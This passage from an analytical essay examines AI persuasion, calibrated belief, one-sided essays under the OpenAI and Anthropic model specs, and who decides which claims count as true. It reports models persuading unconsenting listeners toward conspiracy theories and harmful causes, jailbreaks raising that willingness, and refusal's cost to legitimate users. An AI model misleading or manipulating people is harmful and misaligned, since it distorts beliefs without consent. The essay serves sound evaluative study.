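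Training on real listeners would correct an average error like this, because the model would learn which words produce which beliefs. It couldn't correct for differences between listeners who read the same word. With a varied audience, the expected Brier loss is

$$p(1-p) + (\bar b - p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

where $\bar b$ is the average belief. Some studies find that people split into two camps on "possible", one near zero and the other near 50%. Suppose that a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and that half of the readers take "possible" to mean 5% and half take it to mean 50%. The average belief of 27.5% is nearly right, but the expected loss is 0.26. It would have been 0.25 if everyone had stayed at 50%.

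Other phrases do better. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies and finds that people read "very likely" as 85% on average. Percentages, which Band and colleagues' model used often, seem safer still, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that some users take "85% confident" to mean that someone has already verified the answer.

### Hedges in the wrong place

A model that hedges everything would be worse at correcting plain falsehoods. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response that was hedged, neutral or very confident. Hedged responses moved beliefs toward the AI's position by 10.6 points, neutral ones by 15.6 and very confident ones by 13.2.

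The AI was right about every factual claim, so none of its hedges on those claims were warranted. In one response, it cited an encyclopedia but still wrote only that the 2016 Summer Olympics "might be" in Rio de Janeiro. The figures combine facts and opinions, so the loss from hedging may be different for facts alone. The neutral version beat the very confident one, which is encouraging because a model with high confidence in a fact can then just state it.

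A proper scoring rule doesn't reward hedges like these. If a model gives the Moon landing hoax a probability of one in a thousand, its expected reward is highest when the listener also ends up at one in a thousand, and an unnecessary "might" would lower it. The danger comes from models whose uncertainty is a poor guide to which of their claims are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed only on actual errors with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty. People's acceptance of correct statements changed little when only errors were hedged (79% before, 74% after). When the model hedged by its own uncertainty, 31% of its hedges fell on correct statements, and acceptance of those statements dropped from 87% to 49%.

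### Listeners with evidence of their own

A listener may know something the model doesn't. Suppose a model puts the chance that a used car has a sound engine at 70%, based on its age and mileage. The buyer has heard a knocking noise that is three times as likely if the engine is bad. The odds in favour of a sound engine fall from 7:3 to 7:9, so the buyer should be about 44% confident. If the model persuades the buyer to be 70% confident, it has led them to ignore the evidence from the noise.

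In principle, scoring the buyer's belief against the actual state of the engine would handle this correctly. The model would get a higher reward for asking about noises, or for explaining how well age and mileage usually predict an engine's condition, than for insisting on its own estimate. But existing methods don't let the model learn this. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore their own knowledge, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their simulated listener the same instruction. Both also trained on single responses, so the model could not benefit from asking a question.

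Conversation also makes it harder to calibrate the model's own confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that existing methods of estimating a model's confidence were less well calibrated on the second turn than on the first, for all three small models it tested.

### Claims that never resolve

Every scoring rule needs an outcome, and Jones and colleagues point out that historical, interpersonal and political questions may never get one. A developer can wait for a forecast to resolve, but a single result proves little about whether the forecast was calibrated. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, about 30% of the events to which a perfect forecaster gives a 70% chance don't happen. The developer can therefore check calibration only across many claims.

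The remaining option is to train on settled questions and hope that the habit carries over to disputed ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) partly supports this hope. It measured models' beliefs after showing them scientific evidence. Without special training, the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, scored worse than a constant answer of 50%. Training on proper scoring rules brought the best Brier score down to 0.177. The calibration carried over to new scientific fields, but the ability to tell true claims from false ones didn't. On a disputed question, a model trained this way might express suitable uncertainty but be little help in judging which claims are true.

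The poor scores before training are also another reason to be wary of simulated readers.

### Persuading or informing

A model trained this way is still meant to influence what people believe, so it fits the broad definition of persuasion given at the start. But "informing" describes its aim better, because persuading ordinarily implies taking a side, and this model doesn't take one. It would sometimes argue someone out of excessive confidence in a true claim. Informing needn't be less effective than persuading. In the debunking experiments, telling the model to inform people worked about as well as telling it to persuade them.

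Training models to leave people with calibrated beliefs shares two problems with the truth-signed reward. The developer still has to penalise fabrication separately, and someone else could misuse the training to leave people 90% sure of any claim.

A simple test would show whether a model is calibrating its listeners' beliefs or only persuading them. The listeners would start out 95% sure of claims that the model also favours but that warrant only 70% confidence. A model that calibrates would lower their confidence towards 70%, while one that only persuades would leave it at 95%.

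## Requests for one-sided essays and devil's-advocate arguments

A model that always left people with accurate beliefs would make a poor practice partner for a debating team. Debaters have to defend whichever side they draw, lawyers need to rehearse against the other side's case, and novelists need characters who are persuasive and wrong. Costello and colleagues could not have run their experiments if every model had refused to promote a conspiracy theory. But anyone can copy an argument written for one of these purposes and send it to people who don't know why it was written.

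### Who reads the argument and what they know

The same argument can be useful or harmful depending on its reader. The table covers a false claim, a contested policy and a well-supported claim, each in three situations.

| Claim | Essay the user reads as an exercise | Devil's advocate against the user's own view | Message to people unaware of its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism (false) | A student studies the case she will have to answer in a debate | A nurse practises answering worried parents | Parents take it as advice and skip the vaccine |
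| Cities should limit buildings to three storeys (contested) | A planning student defends her assigned side | A councillor who favours towers looks for weak points in her plan | Residents mistake a landlord's campaign for a neighbour's opinion |
| Smoking causes lung cancer (well supported) | A pupil practises persuasive writing | A smoker who doubts it asks to hear the evidence | Readers believe something true because of a patient who never existed |

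Readers who asked for a one-sided case know how the model chose the evidence. In the sleep-supplement example, 30 positive reviews and 20 negative ones left a user 98% sure that a useless product worked. A user who had asked for the best possible case would know that the chatbot would have found 30 positive reviews whether or not the product worked. The reviews would give that user no evidence, so a credence of 50% should stay at 50%. If the user then posts the same reviews on a forum, strangers who take them for a fair sample will end up 98% sure that the product works.

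Real people are less careful than this. Debunking still worked on people who knew the AI would try to change their minds, and Claude misled quiz takers who knew it might be unhelpful. Neither group had asked for the argument, and people who choose to hear the other side may be more on guard, but an exercise probably still carries some risk for the user. The nurse accepts that risk when she asks for the exercise, but the parents in the last column haven't agreed to any risk.

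A student, a nurse and a propagandist can all type the same request, so the request alone often doesn't show how the text will be used. A request for fifty versions in different voices, or an instruction to hide who is behind the message, may point to propaganda. The problem is easier when the model is talking directly to the person who will hear the argument, because the conversation shows whether that person asked for a one-sided argument.

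### OpenAI's rules

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI told its models to generally fulfil requests for a perspective from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In one sample answer, the model argues for the three-storey limit without counterarguments. In another, it makes a case for Stalin as a good leader but first acknowledges that his regime caused millions of deaths. When the user hasn't asked for one side, models should follow the evidence on factual questions and present several perspectives on moral ones. They must never steer users toward an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis.

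A false factual claim is not obviously an "opinion", so no rule clearly covers the vaccine essay. The default against lying, which explicit instructions can override, protects third parties as well as users. OpenAI also lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article, because it doesn't count this as lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. That reasoning applies to the user, but not to someone who later sees the statistics without the satire. For such cases, OpenAI relies on its usage policies, which may penalise people who use a model's output to mislead others.

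The rule on politics is stricter, and neither users nor developers can override it. Models may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. They also shouldn't tailor political arguments to a user, even one who asks to have his own mind changed. In OpenAI's example, a father of two daughters asks the model to challenge his choice of candidate, and it gives him general arguments for the other side and information relevant to his interests. If the model tailored its arguments to him, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

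This rule does little to favour the truth. It forbids a tailored letter even if every claim in it is accurate, and it doesn't cover a false message written for everyone. Personalisation also added very little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a ban on targeting removes little of a model's persuasive power. (Messages that exploit a particular person's fears may be a different matter.)

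OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values. One is honesty, which now means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A covert persuasive message fits badly with human agency if that value covers the message's recipients as well as the user.

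Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, despite many wording changes. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to every detail. Under the new version, models should also consider what users might want on reflection, such as whether they would regret sending an angry email. A model can raise the point but should leave the decision to the user. In persuasive writing, a model might similarly warn a campaigner that readers may feel deceived, though this would help only if the campaigner cares how readers feel.

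### Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertion

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and is central to their training. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which speakers offer as their own view, from performative ones, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that playing devil's advocate or another character is performative.

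OpenAI and Anthropic reach the same answer for the student and the nurse, but for different reasons. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that the user has turned off. Under Anthropic's distinction, the argument isn't a lie because the user knows it is a performance.

The difference between performative and sincere argument matters when the instructions come from someone other than the user. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a developer have a chatbot argue against affirmative action to users who may not know about the instruction, though some forms of deception would break the usage policies. An argument is performative only if its audience knows it is a performance, and these users may not. The distinction helps less when an essay is shared outside the conversation, because it looks sincere to everyone who receives it afterwards, even though it was performative for the person who requested it.

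Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for a debating coach to predict what a model will write. A model that uses judgement can respond to clues the rules don't cover, but it may answer two similar requests differently.

Neither document is a reliable guide to what a model will do. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly declined a task that OpenAI's rules appeared to allow, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually argued for the theory to people who had not agreed to hear arguments that might not reflect its views.

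### Measuring attempts to persuade

Tests of behaviour are therefore needed as well as published rules. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. One model plays the persuader and another the listener for several turns. An automated evaluator then judges whether the persuader tried to shape the listener's beliefs or behaviour. A clumsy attempt to recruit someone to a violent movement counts as much as a skilful one, which makes sense for a safety test because a more persuasive model may succeed where this one failed. Using simulated listeners also avoids exposing people to the arguments.

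The topics include conspiracy theories, controversial issues and plainly harmful subjects such as incitement and radicalisation. Many models, both open and closed, often attempted persuasion on harmful topics that they always refused to help with directly. Jailbreaking, which means using prompts that get around a model's safeguards, could make them more willing. (GPT-5.1 later did much better on the clearly harmful topics, though not on conspiracy theories.)

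The gap between refusing to help and agreeing to persuade is worrying. A model that refuses to write a recruitment pamphlet but tries to recruit someone in conversation is complying in the most dangerous of the three situations, a conversation with an unsuspecting listener. Developers may have trained the models to refuse mainly requests for harmful information, in which case the refusals may not have carried over to persuasive conversations.

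A high score isn't always bad, however, because a debating student wants a model that will argue either side of a controversial issue. Researchers would learn more about one-sided writing if they ran each topic three times, once with a listener who had asked for an exercise, once with one who wanted a devil's advocate, and once with one who didn't know the argument was one-sided. A well-behaved model would argue for the vaccine claim in the first two cases and decline in the third.

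### Four policies compared

| Policy | Cost to legitimate users | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in full | None | Nothing in advance; the developer can act only after misuse |
| Comply, with a label or counterpoints | Small for essays, larger for speeches and fiction | Some misunderstanding by the user |
| Argue with true statements only | Weaker cases for false claims; no invented facts for fiction or satire | Fabricated evidence |
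| Refuse | The whole value of the text | This model's help, unless the user rephrases |

A label doesn't inform third parties once someone deletes it. When people do see a label, its effect depends on what it says. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, labelling a chatbot as AI had almost no effect, while showing people its instructions halved the shift in opinion. The label "This essay gives one side because the user asked for it" should therefore work better than "AI-generated". OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibit the worst material even with a disclaimer, for example a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group.

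Counterpoints are harder to remove if the model weaves them into the text, but doing so would ruin a debate speech. The model also has to choose fair ones. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. This standard suits the three-storey limit quite well. For vaccines and autism, it may push a model to make the false claim look better supported than it is, since believers might not approve of anything less. But approval from the side being represented would be a useful test for devil's advocacy, because people who hold a view are good judges of whether an argument represents it.

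Limiting GPT-4o to true statements cut the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories by about 60%, though the model could still use true statements to mislead. The restriction should barely limit what the model can write for the planning student, since both sides of her question have enough real evidence. It limits the model more when the claim is false, which is also when the restriction is most useful.

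Refusal prevents the most misuse, but it also turns away the nurse. OpenAI's 2025 rules treat refusing to discuss a polarising topic as pursuing an agenda, because the refusal implicitly endorses the prevailing account. Refusal also depends on the model correctly judging which claims are false, and a determined propagandist can use another model.

An invented calculation compares these drawbacks. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who request the vaccine essay have a good reason, and each gets one unit of benefit. The other two use it to mislead people, and each does 60 units of harm. Full compliance gives a net loss of 22 units, and refusal gives zero. Suppose a rule allowing only true statements removes a tenth of the benefit and cuts the harm to 39% of its former level, in proportion to the fall in GPT-4o's effect. The net gain is then about 42 units.

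With these assumptions, the restriction is the best of the three options when one misuse does between about 8 and 114 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. Below that range full compliance is better, and above it refusal is. The 39% is a rough figure that includes conversations in which GPT-4o changed sides, and real harm may not be proportional to belief shift. But the example shows why a developer who finds full compliance harmful should consider the restriction before choosing refusal.

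### The best case for a wrong view

People who value open inquiry may object even to the milder restriction. You can't know why a view is wrong until you have heard the best case for it, and sometimes the view turns out to be right. If a model argues for unpopular claims less persuasively than it could, its users will refute a weak version of them and become more confident than they should be.

Accurate advocacy can answer most of this. The best case for a view never includes an invented study, and a devil's advocate who cites one teaches the user nothing about whether the view is true. If an honest advocate can find little to say for a claim, the user learns something important about it. A neglected view that is correct needs real evidence to get a fair hearing.

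The nurse also needs to prepare for false claims, because the parents she talks to will raise them. The model can report these claims without asserting them. For example, it can explain that many parents have heard of a 1998 paper suggesting a link between the vaccine and autism, and that the journal later retracted it. If she wants a realistic rehearsal, the model can play a parent who believes the paper and explain the errors afterward. It can also invent studies for a novelist's crank to cite, because readers of a novel know that characters' claims may be false.

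The model can also rebut its own essay afterwards, much as the second speaker does in a debate between models. In the conspiracy experiments, corrective conversations undid the effect of the model arguing for a conspiracy theory, but participants also read a notice about false information, so an ordinary rebuttal may work less well. A debater could still read the rebuttal in a few seconds, but it wouldn't help people who were sent only the essay.

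## Who decides which claims count as true

Every method that ties persuasion to the truth depends on someone deciding which claims are true. This includes the truth-signed reward, the confidence gate, and allowing a model to argue only with true statements. Developers can get true-or-false labels from six main sources. One is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X propose corrections to posts and vote on which ones to show.

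| Source of labels | What it covers | Delay | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers | Arithmetic, dates, code, proofs | None once the questions exist | Whoever writes the answer key |
| Forecasts that later resolve | Events with a clear outcome | Days to decades | Whoever words and settles the questions |
| Expert consensus | Much of science and medicine | Months or years when the evidence changes | Professional bodies, funders, governments |
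| Professional fact-checkers | Prominent public claims | Hours to weeks | Funders and platforms |
| Automated fact-checking | Almost any specific claim | Seconds to minutes | The model's developer, or anyone who can fill the web pages it searches |
| Community Notes | Misleading posts that users notice | 26 hours on average up to January 2025 | Organised groups of raters, and the platform |

The most reliable sources cover the least of what people argue about. Anyone can check a sum, for example, but few public disputes are about arithmetic. Answer keys also contain mistakes, such as the one about flight recorders in the study by Danry and colleagues.

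Forecasts get closer to real disputes, and if the question is worded well, the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The main drawback is the wait for the outcome. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 article on using AI to build tools for finding out what is true, suggests avoiding the wait by training models only on text from before a certain date, then testing them on later events that people already know about. This doesn't help with very long-range forecasts, or with questions that never resolve.

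The figures for fact-checkers mostly measure agreement. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, the correlation between an automated checker and professionals was 0.84. This doesn't show how often either was wrong, since both could be wrong about the same claim.

### When the experts change their minds

Nobody can state an error rate for expert consensus either, because that would require knowing which accepted claims will turn out to be wrong. Individual cases do show that health authorities can be wrong. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. By the end of 2021, the WHO's public guidance described airborne spread.

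A persuader trained in spring 2020 on the WHO's labels would have learned to argue against airborne spread, and correcting the label later would not have changed the model until its developer retrained it. A rule about what AI may say could also have made it harder for an AI to say that the virus was airborne. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a health agency that wanted an AI to tell people this in mid-2020 and would have found it hard to meet a strict standard of truthfulness.

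The case is a reason to date every label and recheck the important ones. It is a poor argument for ignoring experts, because many of the claims that contradicted the WHO in 2020 were false, and a model trained to believe the WHO's critics would probably have done worse.

### Agreement across political sides

Community Notes tries to avoid relying on any single authority. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the core of the algorithm, which models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, from 0 to 1, as

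$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The last term is large when the user's political leaning $f_u$ matches the note's leaning $f_n$. The basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose that 80% of a note's raters lean one way ($f_u=1$) and 20% lean the other ($f_u=-1$), and that $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone. The first group rates the note 0.9 and the second rates it 0.1, so its average rating is 0.74. The algorithm attributes the difference between the groups to politics and estimates $i_n$ at 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A note that everyone rates 0.7 has a lower average but a higher $i_n$ of 0.5, so it appears.

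The few notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on that subject entirely accurate. But about four-fifths of the notes by human writers that had enough ratings to judge stayed undecided, while 10.4% ended up as helpful and 9.0% as unhelpful. Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that for 74% of the misleading posts with an accurate note, the note was never shown to users. A published note is therefore fairly good evidence that a post is misleading, but readers can infer almost nothing about whether a post is true from the lack of one.

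Organised raters could make this worse. Truong and colleagues ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm hid more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition with a realistic number of ratings per note. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, it published only unhelpful ones. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but at that level the bad raters had shifted the verdicts themselves. Coordinated groups making up 5–20% of raters could also suppress notes of a particular leaning. These thresholds depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people rate, so they may be different on X.

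AI now writes many of the notes. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025, but raters still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown as helpful in June 2026. AI writers are faster than people and have helped raise the daily number of such notes by 86%. But the company trained one of the models behind its writer to produce notes that raters will like. As with sycophancy, this could teach a model to sound fair instead of being right, though pleasing both political sides at once is harder than pleasing one user. The study with the 97% figure came out before X allowed AI writers, so it can't show how accurate AI-written notes are.

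Crowds also rely on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. According to research that Miller and colleagues cite, notes about already documented falsehoods are especially likely to link to professional fact-checks. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced a version of Community Notes. If other platforms do the same, crowds will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

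### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose a persuader receives 1,000 claims and argues at full strength for every one labelled true. The labels are wrong for 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The damage depends heavily on how many of the claims are false.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims argued at full strength | True claims argued at full strength | Share of these arguments that are for falsehoods |
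|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 95% | 48 | 48 | 50% |

In the last row, half of the model's strongest arguments are for falsehoods, even though the labels are 95% accurate. A service that people mainly use to discuss conspiracy theories could be close to this case. In the conspiracy experiments, 91% of the theories that participants chose were rated false in fact-checking.

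A third label, "unsettled", would help if labellers could tell where they are likely to be wrong. If four-fifths of their mistakes were among the claims they labelled unsettled, the number in the second row would drop from 25 to 5. The model would also stop arguing at full strength for the true claims in that group.

Another obvious remedy is to ask three models and take the majority verdict. If each is wrong about 5% of claims and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two make a mistake on the same claim. The chance of that is

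$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007$$

In the second row, this would cut the false claims argued at full strength from 25 to about 4. But suppose four of the five percentage points come from mistakes that all the models share, such as a misconception common on the web. Then the majority is still wrong about 4% of the time, and the number of these claims only falls to 20. Adding another hundred models with the same misconception would not reduce it further.

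Language models seem to share many mistakes, as Sánchez found across models from six companies. The persuader will often have the same misconception as the model that labels the claims, and neither a confidence gate nor an honesty test would catch it. So a developer would learn more by comparing a model's labels with a different kind of source, such as a laboratory measurement or a resolved forecast, than by asking another model.

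### Proposals for judging AI statements

*Truthful AI* is the most detailed proposal for institutions that could decide which claims count as true. Evans and colleagues proposed banning "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They wanted a standard that outsiders could check without working out what a model believes. They also worried that an honesty rule would reward a developer who gained from a falsehood for building a model that sincerely believed it.

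Evaluators would first decide whether a statement was likely enough to be false, using everything known at the time of the ruling. They would then compare it with the judgements of other AI systems to see whether a reasonable system could have known better when the statement was made. A certifying body would test models before release, and an adjudicating body would rule on complaints afterwards.

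On disputed questions, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence instead of choosing a side. A model could not state flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could say that this seems true in most places and that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Under this rule, a model trying to persuade someone could argue at full strength only for settled claims. Evans and colleagues consider a question settled when the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer.

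They recognized that political interests could capture such a body and compared the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Their safeguards include publishing the reasoning behind rulings, treating many rulings as provisional, and relying on evidence instead of precedent. A developer penalized for a statement could have the penalty reversed if the statement later proved true. They were less sure how many bodies there should be. Having several would prevent any single group from controlling what counts as true, but it would also create more bodies that someone could capture.

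The proposal assumes that people can check an AI's claims, which holds less well now than in 2021, when Evans and colleagues could say that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. They warned that this would change. Once a model knows a subject better than its evaluators do, the evaluators must either penalise claims they can't verify, which wastes the model's knowledge, or accept them, which lets it lie.

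Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought puts more weight on who does the checking. Finnveden wants a government agency that is non-partisan in practice as well as in name, and many verifiers with different political affiliations, so that most people trust at least one. Rival groups could also train their own truth-seeking models and see whether they converge. (Shared training data could make them converge on a mistake too.)

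Independent evaluators would publish the share of a model's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would also check whether the model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. In one of Finnveden's suggested tests, which suits persuasion particularly well, evaluators would quiz people on a topic after they had talked with the model about related matters, and see whether they did better or worse than usual. This could also catch paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Finnveden also warns that people could use a law against blatant falsehoods to push a political agenda.

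By 2026, Forethought expected AI to do much of the work of building such tools, and thought the hard part would be getting people to trust the right ones. An early, mediocre fact-checking tool could win users, recommend itself over its rivals, and become very hard to replace. Someone with an agenda could entrench a tool this way on purpose. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do the work, it will mostly take computing power, which anyone with money can buy. Forethought's main remedy is to make tools open to inspection, so outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Organisations could afford to evaluate the best tools even if they couldn't afford to build them.

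### How governments have defined truthful AI

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order does not regulate the private market.

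The order does not specify who decides what is true, but it takes sides on some questions. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that displaces the commitment to truth. In one of its examples, an image model made a plain factual error by changing the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts whose "incorporation" into a model counts as DEI. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether a model that reported evidence for it would follow the first principle or violate the second.

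The guidance that followed, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), mostly requires documentation. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the seller's own test results on bias, honesty or accuracy. An article in Lawfare objected that this lets companies evaluate themselves, and that the truthfulness requirement is unclear.

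The government has since claimed more power to test models itself. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect in October 2026. Companies objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" in earlier drafts, and it has mostly disappeared, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend a model at any time.

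Whoever writes those tests will in practice decide what counts as truthful for this purpose. The clause applies only to government purchases, but a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model might train every copy to pass the tests.

China's rules apply much more widely, because they cover services offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Providers must also take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required the output to be true and accurate, so regulators in both countries ended up requiring effort instead of results. The political duties can conflict with accuracy. A chatbot that gave a full and correct account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would very probably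 break the rules.

### A few suppliers of arguments

Even if no government controlled the labels, the companies applying them would have a lot of power. McKenna's draft philosophy paper, *Sophistry on Steroids*, describes public debate as a "marketplace of arguments". People can't think of every argument, so they depend on others to supply a fair sample from each side. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, and only a few companies can build the most capable models, so those companies could decide which arguments people mostly hear. McKenna thinks this is a problem even if the companies mean well and promote only what they believe is true.

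McKenna doubted that AI is more persuasive than people, but the argument doesn't require it to be. The later experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters strengthen the worry. But a small campaign can run or adapt an open model without building one, so the production of arguments is less concentrated than McKenna suggests. Concentration is greater among the chatbots that most people consult by default.

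McKenna also doubts that a rule such as "persuade people only of what is true" can settle political disputes, because people will disagree about whether a given use of a chatbot follows it. If a health service used a chatbot to promote a new vaccine, people who distrusted the vaccine would come to distrust the chatbot too, and whether it followed the rule would become another dispute.

One response is to let people choose among models that use different sources of labels, much as they choose among newspapers. A mistake by one labeller would then reach only some users, and a labeller captured by an outside interest would lose customers if they noticed. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar choice among standards. A strict standard could certify models that largely avoid controversial statements, while a looser one would allow such statements with caveats.

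But customers often won't notice. Most of the students with the sycophantic chatbot didn't, and people may simply pick the model that agrees with them. Evans and colleagues also expect the market to supply too little truthfulness, partly because buyers can't detect every falsehood and partly because much of the benefit goes to other people. Being able to choose between models protects people better from a captured labeller than from their own preference for agreement.

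A developer who avoids judging which claims are true still affects what people believe. If 500 of 1,000 requests are for arguments supporting false claims, a model that argues for anything on request will argue at full strength for all 500. A model that relies on labels that are wrong 5% of the time will do so for 25. A model that argues for nothing avoids those 25 but also gives up 475 arguments for true claims.

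This comparison assumes that the mistakes are random. A captured labeller's mistakes would fall on the claims that matter most to whoever captured it, and 25 of those could do more harm than hundreds of falsehoods about trivia. The danger is greatest on political questions, where the labels are also least reliable. A developer could limit the danger by using labels only for settled claims and presenting the evidence on both sides of the rest, but someone would still have to decide which claims are settled.
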